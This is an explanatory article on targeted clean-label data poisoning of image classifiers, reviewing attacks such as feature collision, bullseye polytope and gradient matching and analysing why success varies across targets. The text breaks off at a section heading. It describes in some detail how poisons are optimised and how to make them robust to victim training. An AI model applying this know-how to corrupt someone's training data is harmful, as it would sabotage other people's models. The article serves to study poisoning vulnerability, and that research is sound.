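# Why targeted data poisoning succeeds on some test examples and fails on others, and what average success rates hide

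## What is a targeted poisoning attack, and how is its success counted?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds to the training set, or alters part of it, so that the trained model behaves as they want. This is possible because developers train on huge collections scraped from the web, which are far too large for anyone to inspect item by item. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domain names that the dataset still listed.

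In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker picks one test example, called the target, and one wrong label, called the poison class. They then alter a small part of the training data so that the trained model gives the target that label but behaves the same on everything else. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as a violation of the model's integrity.

Targeted poisoning differs from three related attacks. Indiscriminate poisoning also corrupts training data, but it lowers overall accuracy, which ordinary performance checks will usually reveal. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch, which the attacker must add to an image at test time. Adversarial examples are test inputs that the attacker alters to fool a trained model, without changing its training data.

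Targeted poisoning therefore suits an attacker who cannot change the test input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, but can get material into the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation.

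### The threat model

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants it to pass one particular bag as safe. They can modify only a small part of the training set, and they change those images so slightly that a human checker sees nothing wrong and confirms their labels. The developers train the system, find that it works on held-out images, and deploy it. It continues to work on other bags but passes the attacker's bag as safe.

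Two numbers limit what the attacker can do. The poison budget, written ε, is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter, usually 1% or less. On CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a 1% budget means 500 images. The perturbation bound is the largest change allowed to any pixel of a poisoned image. Common bounds are 8 and 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. In most of this work, the attacker alters images already in the training set instead of adding new ones.

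The altered images also keep their original, correct labels, which researchers call the clean-label condition. Without it the attack is almost trivial, because an attacker who controls labels can insert a copy of the target with the wrong label and let the model memorise it. Clean-label poisons are also harder to spot by eye. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons that altered an image's features but not its label. Some attacks described as clean-label don't qualify, however, because they visibly distort the images. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found such distortions when they re-created several early attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, including a cat that had become unrecognisable, so their benchmark imposes a perturbation bound of 8.

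Studies differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In *Witches' Brew*, the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's model (its arrangement of layers) but not its random starting parameters, the order of the training data, or the random crops and flips that the victim applies during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, assume the attacker also knows the clean training set and the training scheme, because they want to measure the strongest threat a defender could face.

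Both versions assume that the attacker knows the exact target image in advance, which helps the attacker more than the luggage example suggests. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image left to right, the success rate of one early attack fell from 92% to 7%, and images of a real bag on a conveyor belt would vary by more than that.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

The attacker has to choose changes to the training images without controlling the training itself. Written out for a single target, the problem has two levels:

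$$
\min_{\Delta}\;\ell(x_t,y_p;\theta_\Delta)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\theta_\Delta\ \text{minimising}\ \ \ell(x_1+\Delta_1,y_1;\theta)+\dots+\ell(x_N+\Delta_N,y_N;\theta)\ \text{over}\ \theta
$$

Here $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$, a number that gets smaller as the model's prediction for image $x$ gets closer to label $y$. The $N$ training images are $x_1,\dots,x_N$, with correct labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$. The target is $x_t$ and the poison class is $y_p$. The attacker changes training image $i$ by $\Delta_i$, which is zero for every image outside the poison budget and may have no entry that exceeds the perturbation bound.

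The right-hand side describes the victim, who trains as usual by fitting parameters $\theta_\Delta$ to the (partly poisoned) training set. The left-hand side describes the attacker, who searches the permitted changes for those that make the resulting model assign the target to the poison class.

Solving this two-level problem directly is impractical for a deep network. To learn whether slightly brightening one pixel in a training image helps, the attacker would have to trace its effect through an entire training run. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, traced such effects through only a couple of training steps, averaged over 24 models. Even so, Geiping and colleagues put its computation at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), compared with the 40 epochs for which they trained their own CIFAR-10 victim models. Attacks that need less computation solve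 an easier problem, in the hope that its solution also solves the original one.

### Feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching

Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision in 2018. A deep classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer then separates the classes by drawing flat boundaries through the space of features. The attacker takes a base image $x_b$ from the poison class and searches for an altered image $x$ that makes

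$$
\|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2
$$

as small as possible, where $f$ is the map from images to features. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps it looking like the base image, and $\beta$ sets how strictly. The result looks like, say, an ordinary dog and carries the label "dog", but to the network it sits right beside the target, a fish. When the victim trains the final layer, the boundary swings round to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish next to it tends to go along.

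Shafahi and colleagues made a dog-or-fish classifier mislabel all 1,099 of their target images, using one poison image for each. They attribute this to the layer they retrained, which had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit nearly anything.

A collision in one network's feature space may not occur in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore surrounded the target with several poisons. If the target's features lie inside the polytope (a many-sided solid) whose corners are the poisons' features, any linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label must give the target that label too. But their procedure can stop when the target is barely inside the polytope, and the target may then fall outside it in a slightly different network.

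*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed this by requiring the average of the poisons' features to match the target's features, which puts the target near the centre. The attacker trains a set of networks as substitutes for the victim's and imposes the requirement across them. The attack also runs about ten times faster because it no longer has to search for the target's position within the polytope.

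Gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew*, works on the training process instead of the features. A network learns by many small steps, each in a direction that a gradient supplies: the gradient tells how to adjust every parameter so as to change the loss fastest. If the mislabelled target were in the training set, its gradient would steadily push the model towards the poison class. The attacker may not insert it, but can alter permitted images until their combined gradient points the same way. The quantity to minimise is

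$$
\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle g_t,\,g_P\big\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|}
$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, with respect to $\theta$, of the loss $\ell(x_t,y_p;\theta)$ that the mislabelled target would produce, and $g_P$ is the sum of the corresponding gradients for all the poisoned images with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed. Geiping and colleagues match directions and ignore lengths because gradient sizes change enormously in the course of training.

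In practice, the attacker trains one model on only unpoisoned data (a clean model) and holds its parameters $\theta$ fixed. They pick training images from the poison class, make small random changes to them, and improve those changes over 250 steps. They repeat this from eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

The attack aligns the gradients at a single setting of the parameters, but the victim's model will pass through thousands of others. Whether the alignment carries over is an empirical question. Geiping and colleagues tracked it in ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and found that it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but not on clean data. The alignment can also break easily. In one test, the attack always succeeded against victims that trained without random crops and flips, but only 32.5% of the time against victims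 that used them. Simulating the crops and flips while making the poisons raised that rate to 91.25%.

### Training from scratch and transfer learning

How the victim trains matters as much as which attack they face. In training from scratch, the network starts from random parameters and learns every layer on the poisoned data. In transfer learning with a frozen feature extractor, the victim takes a network that someone has already trained on clean data, leaves it unchanged, and trains only a new final layer on a smaller dataset that contains the poisons. (There is a middle course, in which the victim starts from the ready-made network and retrains all of it.)

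Freezing the feature extractor helps an attacker who knows that extractor, because the poisons' features stay where the attacker put them and only the boundary moves. When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer change, the boundary hardly moved. The network adjusted its early layers so that the poison's features returned to those of its own class, and the target's features did not move with them. To reach success rates of up to 60%, they needed around 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image.

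In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time against a frozen extractor that the attacker knew, but 2.33% of the time against networks trained from scratch. Gradient matching, which its inventors designed for training from scratch, succeeded 26% of the time against those networks. The ranking reversed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time against networks trained from scratch and gradient matching 32%.

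These attacks date from 2018 to 2020 and are still the usual test cases. In papers from autumn 2026, Han and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each used all three, with gradient matching for training from scratch and feature collision for transfer learning.

### Counting successes

An attack succeeds only if the poisoned model assigns the target the poison class. Suppose the target is a photograph of a plane and the poison class is "bird". If the model labels the plane a ship, the attack has failed. Geiping and colleagues note that the model usually stops assigning the correct label before it starts assigning the poison class, so counting every misclassification as a success would give higher success rates. The two counts agree only when there are just two classes, such as dogs and fish. A clean model already assigns some targets the poison class, and these would count as successes even if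 the attack did nothing. Xu and colleagues removed such cases from part of their analysis.

The basic unit of counting is the trial: one training run on a poisoned dataset, followed by a check of the label that the model gives the target. Chance enters an experiment at several points before that check. The experimenter typically draws at random:

- the target, often by first drawing its true class
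- the poison class
- the training images that the attack will alter
- the training seed, which fixes the network's starting parameters, the order of the data and the random crops and flips

A target and a poison class form a target-class pair. After drawing a pair and making its poisons, the experimenter can retrain on the same poisoned dataset with new seeds, and the outcome may differ between trials. The pair's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these trials in which the trained model classifies the target as the poison class. With eight trials per pair, a common number for training from scratch, the ASR can take only nine values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 12.5 percentage points. The average ASR is the mean of these rates over all pairs in the experiment.

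Take an invented experiment with three pairs and eight trials each:

| Target and poison class | Successful trials | ASR of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A frog, to become "truck" | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| A cat, to become "plane" | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| A ship, to become "dog" | 0 of 8 | 0% |

The average attack success rate (ASR) is (100 + 87.5 + 0) / 3 = 62.5%, and a paper would normally report only this number as the attack's strength.

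Some experiments run each pair only once. Xu and colleagues do this for transfer learning, where little varies between runs because the extractor is frozen. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues ran 20 trials for each attack and perturbation bound, using a different pair each time. Without a defence, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials, gradient matching in 75–100% and feature collision in 15–35%, depending on the bound. These figures are also called ASR, but here 95% means that 19 of 20 pairs succeeded on their only attempt.

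## How much does success differ from one target to another?

The most direct measurement comes from Xu and colleagues. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and used gradient matching, with a 1% poison budget, to try to make models misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes. They ran eight trials for each of the 900 target-class pairs, or 7,200 poisoned training runs in total.

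The average ASR over the 900 pairs was 78.94%. Xu and colleagues also give the share of pairs that succeeded every time (58.67%) and the share with an ASR below 40% (17.44%). With eight trials, an ASR below 40% means at most three successes, so the rest of this table follows by arithmetic:

| Successful trials out of 8 | Number of pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 528 | 58.67% |
| 4 to 7 | 215 | 23.89% |
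| 0 to 3 | 157 | 17.44% |

Few pairs therefore had an ASR close to the average. Fewer than a quarter had an ASR from 50% to 87.5%. The attack succeeded in every trial for 528 pairs, and the other 372 had an average ASR of about 49%. Chance differences between trials widen the spread somewhat, but they could not make it this wide if every pair had the same underlying success rate.

A clean model should produce very few of these successes. *Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports that clean models have an accuracy above 90% on planes. When a model misclassifies a plane, it gives it only one of the nine possible wrong labels. On average, a clean model should therefore produce the attacker's result for fewer than 10 of the 900 pairs.

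### Hard pairs and hard images

These percentages are shares of pairs, although Xu and colleagues describe them as shares of samples. The figure of 58.67% for planes matches 528 of 900 pairs, whereas 58.67% of 100 images would not be a whole number of images. It therefore doesn't mean that 58.67% of the planes are easy to poison.

This matters because the same histogram could arise in very different ways. The 157 hard pairs might belong to as few as 18 planes that resist almost every poison class, in which case those planes are close to safe. Or the pairs might be spread over all 100 planes, with one or two difficult poison classes for each. Then no plane would be safe from an attacker who doesn't mind which wrong label the plane gets, since most poison classes would work.

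Some evidence suggests that success also differs between target images, not just between pairs of image and poison class. Xu and colleagues show three photographs of cars with ASRs of 22.22%, 90.28% and 98.61%. These figures match 16, 65 and 71 successes in 72 trials, which would be eight trials for each of nine poison classes. The cars are not a random sample, because Xu and colleagues chose them to contrast an image that clean models nearly always classify correctly with images that they often get wrong. The 22.22% average could mean that two poison classes worked every time and the other seven never did, or that all nine worked occasionally.

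### How much the poison class matters

In a larger experiment, Xu and colleagues attacked 100 images from each of the ten classes, again with nine poison classes and eight trials per pair, for a total of 72,000 trials. Half were the images in their class that clean models classified correctly most consistently, and the other half were those classified correctly least consistently.

Before comparing poison classes, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs because the model might have assigned the target to the poison class even without an attack. According to the 2025 version of their paper, they dropped a pair if even one of 100 clean models assigned the target to the poison class at the end of training.

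For each true class, the table below shows the poison classes with the lowest and highest average ASR. The number after each ± is the standard deviation, in percentage points, among pairs with the same true class and poison class.

| True class of the target | Hardest poison class | Easiest poison class | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57% ± 42 | 74% ± 35 | 17 |
| Car | 83% ± 28 | 90% ± 23 | 7 |
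| Bird | 60% ± 42 | 84% ± 28 | 24 |
| Cat | 92% ± 21 | 99% ± 5 | 7 |
| Deer | 86% ± 26 | 99% ± 7 | 13 |
| Dog | 91% ± 19 | 98% ± 7 | 7 |
| Frog | 83% ± 26 | 98% ± 7 | 15 |
| Horse | 69% ± 36 | 87% ± 24 | 18 |
| Ship | 67% ± 38 | 93% ± 19 | 26 |
| Truck | 80% ± 28 | 95% ± 11 | 15 |

The choice of poison class changes the average success rate by 7 to 26 points. These differences are probably a little too large, since they compare the highest and lowest of nine averages, which vary somewhat by chance. The spread among images is usually larger. For the hardest poison class, it ranges from 19 points for dogs to 42 for planes and birds.

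By a rough calculation, differences between the poison-class averages account for at most about 6% of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) for planes. The nine averages lie within 17 points of each other, so their standard deviation is at most about 8.5 points. Among planes that share a poison class, the two standard deviations in the table are 35 and 42 points, and the calculation assumes that the other seven classes are similar. The rest of the variance comes from the planes themselves, from particular planes being vulnerable to particular poison classes, and from chance between trials. Poison class would probably account for more of the variance among randomly chosen planes, because taking images from the two extremes exaggerates the differences between images.

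The same table shows how much an average depends on which images it includes. Every poison class has an average success rate of 74% or less against these planes. The first experiment used the same attack and budget, but its average across all nine poison classes was 78.94%. It used the first 100 planes in the test set, while the second experiment used planes from the two extremes and left out pairs that a clean model might already get wrong.

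An average for each poison class can also hide large differences within a single image. "Bird" might be the easiest poison class for one plane and the hardest for another, and these differences would cancel out in the average. Xu and colleagues therefore compared every pair of the nine poison classes for each image, which gives 36 comparisons. The differences in ASR that they plot range from 0 to 100 points, so for at least one image, one poison class succeeded in all eight trials and another in none. They don't report how common such extreme cases are.

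### Counting the poisons that each target needs

Researchers had seen differences between targets long before this, but they rarely set out to measure them. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a different measure, the number of training images they had to alter before a given target's predicted label changed.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" used transfer learning with a frozen feature extractor, Inception v3, to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. The resulting model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. The paper then attacked each of those 591 images separately.

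Their attack estimates how a small change to a training image $x$, with label $y$, would affect the target $x_t$, with correct label $y_t$:

$$
\mathcal{I}=-\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_t;\theta)^{\top}\;H^{-1}\;\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta)
$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The last factor measures how each pixel of $x$ affects the gradient that $x$ contributes to training. Multiplying by $-H^{-1}$ turns this into an estimate of how the trained parameters would shift, and the first factor turns that shift into a change in the target's loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the target's loss, retrains the last layer, and repeats this 100 times. Koh and Liang kept the changes so small that rounding the pixels to whole numbers would erase them.

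The number of targets that changed label rose quickly with the number of altered images:

| Altered training images, out of 1,800 | Targets that changed label, out of 591 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 335 (57%) |
| 2 | about 455 (77%) |
| 10 | 590 (all but one) |

One altered image was enough for more than half of the targets, but nearly a quarter withstood two, and one target withstood ten. Luck in training is unlikely to explain these differences, because retraining only the last layer amounts to logistic regression, where different starting points lead to nearly the same solution.

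The experiment also shows that how much the targets appear to vary depends on the strength of the attack. The targets split into two large groups when one image is altered, but look almost identical when ten are. On the same network and task, the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues flipped every target with one poisoned image. A 100% success rate means that the attack was strong enough for the hardest target in the sample, but it doesn't measure how much harder that target was than the rest.

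*Datamodels* (2022) used a similar measure on CIFAR-10. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts how a network will classify one test image, based on which images it was trained on. The formula gives each training image a weight, which can be used to find the images that matter most for that target. For half of the test set, mislabeling 35 images chosen this way for each target (0.07% of the training data) was enough to flip the prediction. This estimate comes from 300 randomly chosen test images, with 20 models trained on each altered dataset.

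Changing labels breaks the clean-label condition, so the figure of 35 does not apply to attacks such as gradient matching. But these targets were a random sample of CIFAR-10 test images, which the dog-or-fish task does not provide. The results show that a typical test image depends on very few training images, though half of the test set needs more than 35 wrong labels under the same method.

### Attacking outliers

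Shafahi and colleagues suggested early on that an attacker could exploit these differences by choosing the target carefully. They attacked the 50 plane images that a clean CIFAR-10 model classified correctly but with the least confidence, because they expected such outliers to be easier to push into another class. They used 50 poisoned images of frogs against each target, and the victim retrained every layer.

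The attack succeeded against 70% of these planes, compared with 53% of randomly chosen targets. (The rate of about 60% that they report elsewhere for 50 poisons belongs to a different task, in which dogs were the poisons and birds the targets.)

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 70% rate means the attack succeeded on 35 of 50 planes. Shafahi and colleagues ran 30 trials for each of their random-target settings, and 16 successes in 30 would give 53%. If the figure comes from one of those settings, the 17-point gap is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily account for it. The experiment also attacked each outlier only once, so we can't tell whether the other 15 planes were harder targets or whether a second trial would have succeeded.

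### All the class pairs in CIFAR-10

Most early papers tested only one or two combinations of true class and poison class, usually dogs against birds and frogs against planes. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tested all 100 combinations of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to find out whether those two were typical. Ten of the 100 are trivial because the true class and poison class are the same.

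For each combination, they attacked the first five test images of the true class and trained two victim models per image. To make so many runs feasible, they used only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, with a poison budget of 10%. The attack had some success with every combination. The two usual choices were about average, with dogs against birds slightly easier than frogs against planes. Truck images were the hardest to get misclassified and frog images the easiest. Trucks were also the least effective poisons, while cars, cats, deer, frogs and horses tied as the most effective.

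The ranking of true classes is weakly supported because it is based on so few images. The result for trucks comes from 90 victim models, excluding the trivial combination, but from only five photographs of trucks. Trucks may be hard to poison in general, or the first five in the test set may happen to be hard, and training more models on the same five photographs would not show which. If success rates for individual images within a class have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is in the range that Xu and colleagues found, then an average over five images has a standard error of about 13 points, enough to reorder many of the classes.

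The later experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that the ranking doesn't hold in general. Planes were harder targets than trucks whatever the poison class, with an average ASR of at most 74% against planes and at least 80% against trucks. Frogs were easier than average, but cats and dogs were easier still. The two experiments differ in attack, network, amount of training data and choice of images, so they don't show which of these changed the order.

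Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of the individual image much better. They always used frogs as poisons and planes as targets, and attacked the first 20 planes separately, training multiple victim models for each (20 according to the text, 12 according to the chart's caption). Success was "highly variable" from plane to plane, and they concluded that it depended more on the particular image than on the combination of classes. The experiment clearly shows that success varies between images, but the claim that the image matters more than the classes relies on comparing these 20 planes from one combination with the 100-combination study, where each result mixes five images.

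A stability check by Huang and colleagues helps rule out another explanation for why some pairs fail, which is that the attacker had bad luck when making the poisons. They made six separate sets of 500 poisoned dog images, all aimed at the same bird, and trained 300 victim models on each set. The results for the six sets overlapped almost perfectly, with roughly half the models in each calling the bird a dog, rather than nearly all or nearly none. The check covered only this one pair.

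Huang and colleagues found that targets differed, so they averaged across them. For their main results, they attacked ten images per combination, trained six models for each image, and pooled the 60 outcomes into one success rate.

### Separating the class from the image

Each of these experiments found that some targets were harder than others under a fixed attack, but they differ in how well they can explain the difficulty. A pair of target image and poison class may be hard because of the target's true class, the poison class, the individual image, or a particular match between the image and the poison class. Telling these causes apart requires many images per class, several poison classes for each image, and repeated trials for each pair.

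| Experiment | Targets | Poison classes per target | Trials per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | 591 dogs and fish | 1 | 1 at each number of altered images |
| Shafahi and colleagues, outliers | 50 planes | 1 | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues, all combinations | 5 images from each of 10 classes | 9, without the trivial one | 2 |
| Huang and colleagues, planes only | 20 planes | 1 | 12 or 20 |
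| Xu and colleagues, planes only | 100 planes | 9 | 8 |
| Xu and colleagues, all classes | 100 images from each of 10 classes | 9 | 8 |

The experiments before those of Xu and colleagues each used too few poison classes per target, too few images per class, or both. With only one poison class per target, researchers can't tell whether an image resists poisoning in general or only resists that class. Five images per class are too few to tell whether the class is hard or those five images happened to be hard.

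Both experiments by Xu and colleagues have enough images, poison classes and trials to separate the effects. But the 900-pair experiment covers only one true class, and its histogram pools the nine results for each plane with those of the other planes. The larger experiment covers every class but uses images from the two extremes, so it can't show how much ordinary test images differ. A table of the 900 results with one row per plane and one column per poison class would show, at least for planes, whether the 157 hard pairs belong to a few resistant images or are spread across most of them.

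## Why are some test examples easier to flip?

To flip a target, meaning to change its predicted label, the attacker has to outweigh what the clean training data contributes to that prediction. Predictions that rest on very little of that data should therefore be easier to flip than those that rest on a lot.

### A weighted vote

Suppose a classifier compares a test image with the training images most similar to it. Each of these adds weight to its own label, and the label with the most weight wins. Here are three invented frogs, with every weight set to 1:

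| Target | Weight for "frog" | Weight for "truck" | Share for "frog" | Lead of "frog" | Poisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested frog | 12 | 9 | 57% | 3 | 4 |
| Isolated frog | 4 | 1 | 80% | 3 | 4 |
| Typical frog | 30 | 2 | 94% | 28 | 29 |

The attacker wants the label "truck". They take truck images that have no bearing on the frog and alter them until they count as similar to it. The labels stay correct, but each poison now adds some weight $w$ to "truck". If "frog" leads by $L$, the number of poisons $m$ must satisfy

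$$
m>\frac{L}{w}
$$

With $w=1$, it takes 4 poisons to flip the contested frog and 29 to flip the typical frog. If a tight perturbation bound keeps the poisons less similar to the target, so that $w=0.5$, it takes 7 and 57 poisons, respectively.

The lead also depends on the poison class. The contested frog has no ships near it, so "frog" leads "ship" by 12. An attacker who wants "ship" therefore needs 13 poisons instead of 4.

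The classifier favours "frog" by 80% to 20% for the isolated frog, compared with 57% to 43% in the other case, yet the same four poisons flip both. Only five training images influence the prediction for the isolated frog.

The number of changes needed depends on the kind of tampering. Changing a neighbouring frog's label to "truck" shifts the lead by two, so the contested frog needs only two such changes and the typical frog needs 15. Removing a neighbouring frog shifts the lead by one, the same as adding a poison, but removal works only if there is already some weight for "truck". If a frog's only neighbours were four other frogs, removing them would not get it classified as a truck, whereas adding five poisons would.

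Some real classifiers decide locally like this. Nearest-neighbour methods, for example, make a separate decision for each group of similar points. For such classifiers, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that if $n$ training points fall into $k$ groups, some attack that adds at most $n/k$ points will change the resulting classifier more often than not. With 50,000 images in 1,000 groups, that is at most 50 points. The smallest group is the most vulnerable because it has the least data to outweigh.

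### Linear models and collateral damage

A linear classifier has one flat boundary, which can't bend around a single target. Moving the boundary to flip that target may flip many other points too.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how difficult it is to attack whole groups of points. They used linear support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary that has a wide gap on either side. Their attacker can add new points with any features and any label, and succeeds when the model misclassifies at least half of the chosen group. A group's difficulty is the number of poisoned points the attacker needs to succeed, divided by the size of the clean training set.

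They began with 1,430 synthetic datasets, each made of two clouds of points in a plane. They varied the distance between the clouds and the share of points with random labels. They then divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the members of one class within each cluster as a group. They excluded the groups that the clean model already got wrong, which left 12,317.

Groups were harder to flip, on average, when the classes were further apart and had fewer random labels. Nearly all groups were easy to flip when the clean model's accuracy was 70% or lower, but difficulty varied widely when accuracy was higher. In one poorly separated dataset, the hardest illustrated group took 70 poisons for 2,000 training points, or 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, the illustrated groups took between just over 5% and just under 36%. If neural networks follow the same pattern, targets on CIFAR-10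 should differ widely in difficulty, because clean models are accurate on it.

The researchers found that a group's difficulty correlated strongly with how much a model's loss on the clean data must rise for the model to misclassify the group. Difficulty correlated only weakly with the group's size and with the clean model's accuracy and loss on the group.

The reason lies in what training does. Let $C(\theta)$ be a model's total loss on the clean data and $P(\theta)$ its total loss on the poisons. The victim picks the parameters that minimise the sum. For training to prefer an altered model $\theta_p$ to the clean model $\theta_c$, the altered model must save at least as much on the poisons as it loses on the clean data (leaving aside any penalty on large parameters):

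$$
C(\theta_p)-C(\theta_c)\;\le\;P(\theta_c)-P(\theta_p)
$$

If each poison can offset at most $s$ of the increase in $C$, the attacker needs at least $\big(C(\theta_p)-C(\theta_c)\big)/s$ poisons. This has the same form as $L/w$, except that the numerator is now how much worse the model does on everything else it has to get right.

Location explains much of that damage. An earlier web article by the same researchers, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), shows that groups at the edge of a cloud are easy to flip because the boundary can move past them while affecting few other points. One group in the middle of a cloud took more than 800 poisons, since any boundary that flipped it also flipped many of its neighbours. Distance from the boundary isn't enough to predict how many poisons a group will take. Rose and colleagues show two groups of similar size, at about the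 same distance from the boundary and both classified perfectly by the clean model, where one took twice as many poisons as the other.

However, part of a group's apparent difficulty can come from the attack, which works towards an altered model chosen in advance. For one group, the attack needed 87 poisons with a well-chosen altered model and 647 with a poor one. The researchers therefore tried many altered models for each group and kept the smallest successful attack, but a better method might still change how the groups rank by difficulty.

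### The census data

The same researchers repeated the experiment on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They defined groups by up to three attributes, such as occupation and marital status, and attacked only the people in each group who earned less than that. In 1,602 of the 4,338 groups, the clean model already misclassified at least half of the members, which left 2,736 non-trivial attacks.

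Difficulty again varied widely, and the extra loss on clean data was again the best guide to it. In one example from the 2022 article, the clean model classified two groups perfectly, but the attack on people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned points (about 9.5% of the 15,682 training points), while the attack on divorced craft and repair workers took 281 (about 1.8%).

The never-married group must be far larger, so this pair doesn't separate size from other differences. The 2023 paper includes a better-matched pair, two groups of women in clerical jobs that are similar in size and both classified perfectly. They differ only in how the census records their relationship status. The difficulty was 7% for the group listed as "not in family" and 2% for the group listed as "unmarried".

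Rose and colleagues also looked for an explanation in everyday terms. Among perfectly classified groups of similar size, those with more high earners who shared the same attributes were easier to flip, which fits the idea of a contested neighbourhood. But difficulty still varied a lot among groups with a similar proportion of high earners.

### From groups to single examples

The inequality above holds for a single target as well as for a group, so a target should be harder to flip if flipping it damages the model's fit to the clean data. The counts from the group attacks don't apply to a clean-label attack on one image, which must keep correct labels and flip that specific image. The group attacks could use any label and had to flip only half of the members.

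Single examples probably also differ more than groups do. In early experiments, Rose and colleagues required the model to misclassify every member of a group, and a few outliers often determined how many poisons that took. They therefore lowered the requirement to half the group, but this hides differences within the group.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked how few training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier can fit all the training labels and mislabel a given test point. For one handwritten 0, changing two of 1,404 training labels was enough that such a classifier could label it "4".

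These counts have two limitations. First, they include every training point that a linear classifier would get wrong anyway. On a census dataset with 80,136 training points, the upper limit for nearly 60% of test points was around 3% of the training labels, and ordinary errors may account for much of that 3%. Second, training may not find a classifier that fits the changed labels, even if one exists. When Gupta and colleagues made the changes for each digit and trained on the result, the target received the wrong label only 17% of the time on average.

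Unlike a linear model's boundary, a neural network's can bend, so the network can change its label for one image without changing its labels for neighbouring images. Collateral damage should therefore protect a target less than it does in a linear model. Jagielski and colleagues found some evidence for this when they added mislabelled points to groups of CIFAR-10 images, using as many poisons as the group had training points. Accuracy on the five worst-hit groups fell by 33 percentage points in a small network and by 62 in a larger, pre-trained one. The researchers suggest that larger models may learn boundaries more specific to each group, though the two networks also differed in their pre-training.

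### Data support in neural networks

For neural networks, the nearest thing to the weights in the frog table is the set of weights that Ilyas, Park and colleagues computed for each target in *Datamodels*. Their formula predicts the margin, the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any wrong class. A negative margin means a wrong prediction. The formula is a plain sum:

$$
\text{margin}\;\approx\;b+\sum_{i\in S'}w_i
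$$

Here $S'$ is the set of training images used, $w_i$ is the weight of image $i$ for this target, and $b$ is a constant. They fitted the weights using 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of real networks. The largest positive weights usually belonged to similar-looking images of the target's own class, and the most negative weights to similar-looking images of other classes. So the weighted vote approximates fairly well how a network's average output depends on which images are in its training set.

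They used the weights to estimate each target's data support, the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify the target on average. For the same 300 test images as in their mislabelling experiment, they removed the 10 training images with the largest weights, then 20, 40, and so on up to 1,280, and trained 20 networks each time. From the results they estimated how many images they would have to remove for the average margin to reach zero, and added 20% as a safety allowance. Removing that many images produced the expected misclassification for 92% of the targets.

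A fifth of the test images had an estimated support of fewer than 40 training images, or 0.08% of the training set, and more than a quarter had a support of fewer than 100. The median test image needed an estimated 200 or 250 training images removed (the paper gives both figures).

These are upper estimates, because a better search might find smaller sets. The best alternative method Ilyas and colleagues tried had to remove more than 600 images per target to flip a fifth of the targets, so the estimates depend heavily on the search method.

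Support measured by removal also differs from resistance to wrong labels. As the previous section described, 35 wrong labels were enough to flip half of the test examples, roughly a sixth or a seventh of the number of removals needed. In the frog example, by contrast, changing a label counted only twice as much as removing an image. Ilyas and colleagues explain that consistent mislabelling gives the network a much stronger signal than removing images does, and can flip a target even when its data support is large.

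### Confidence and fragility

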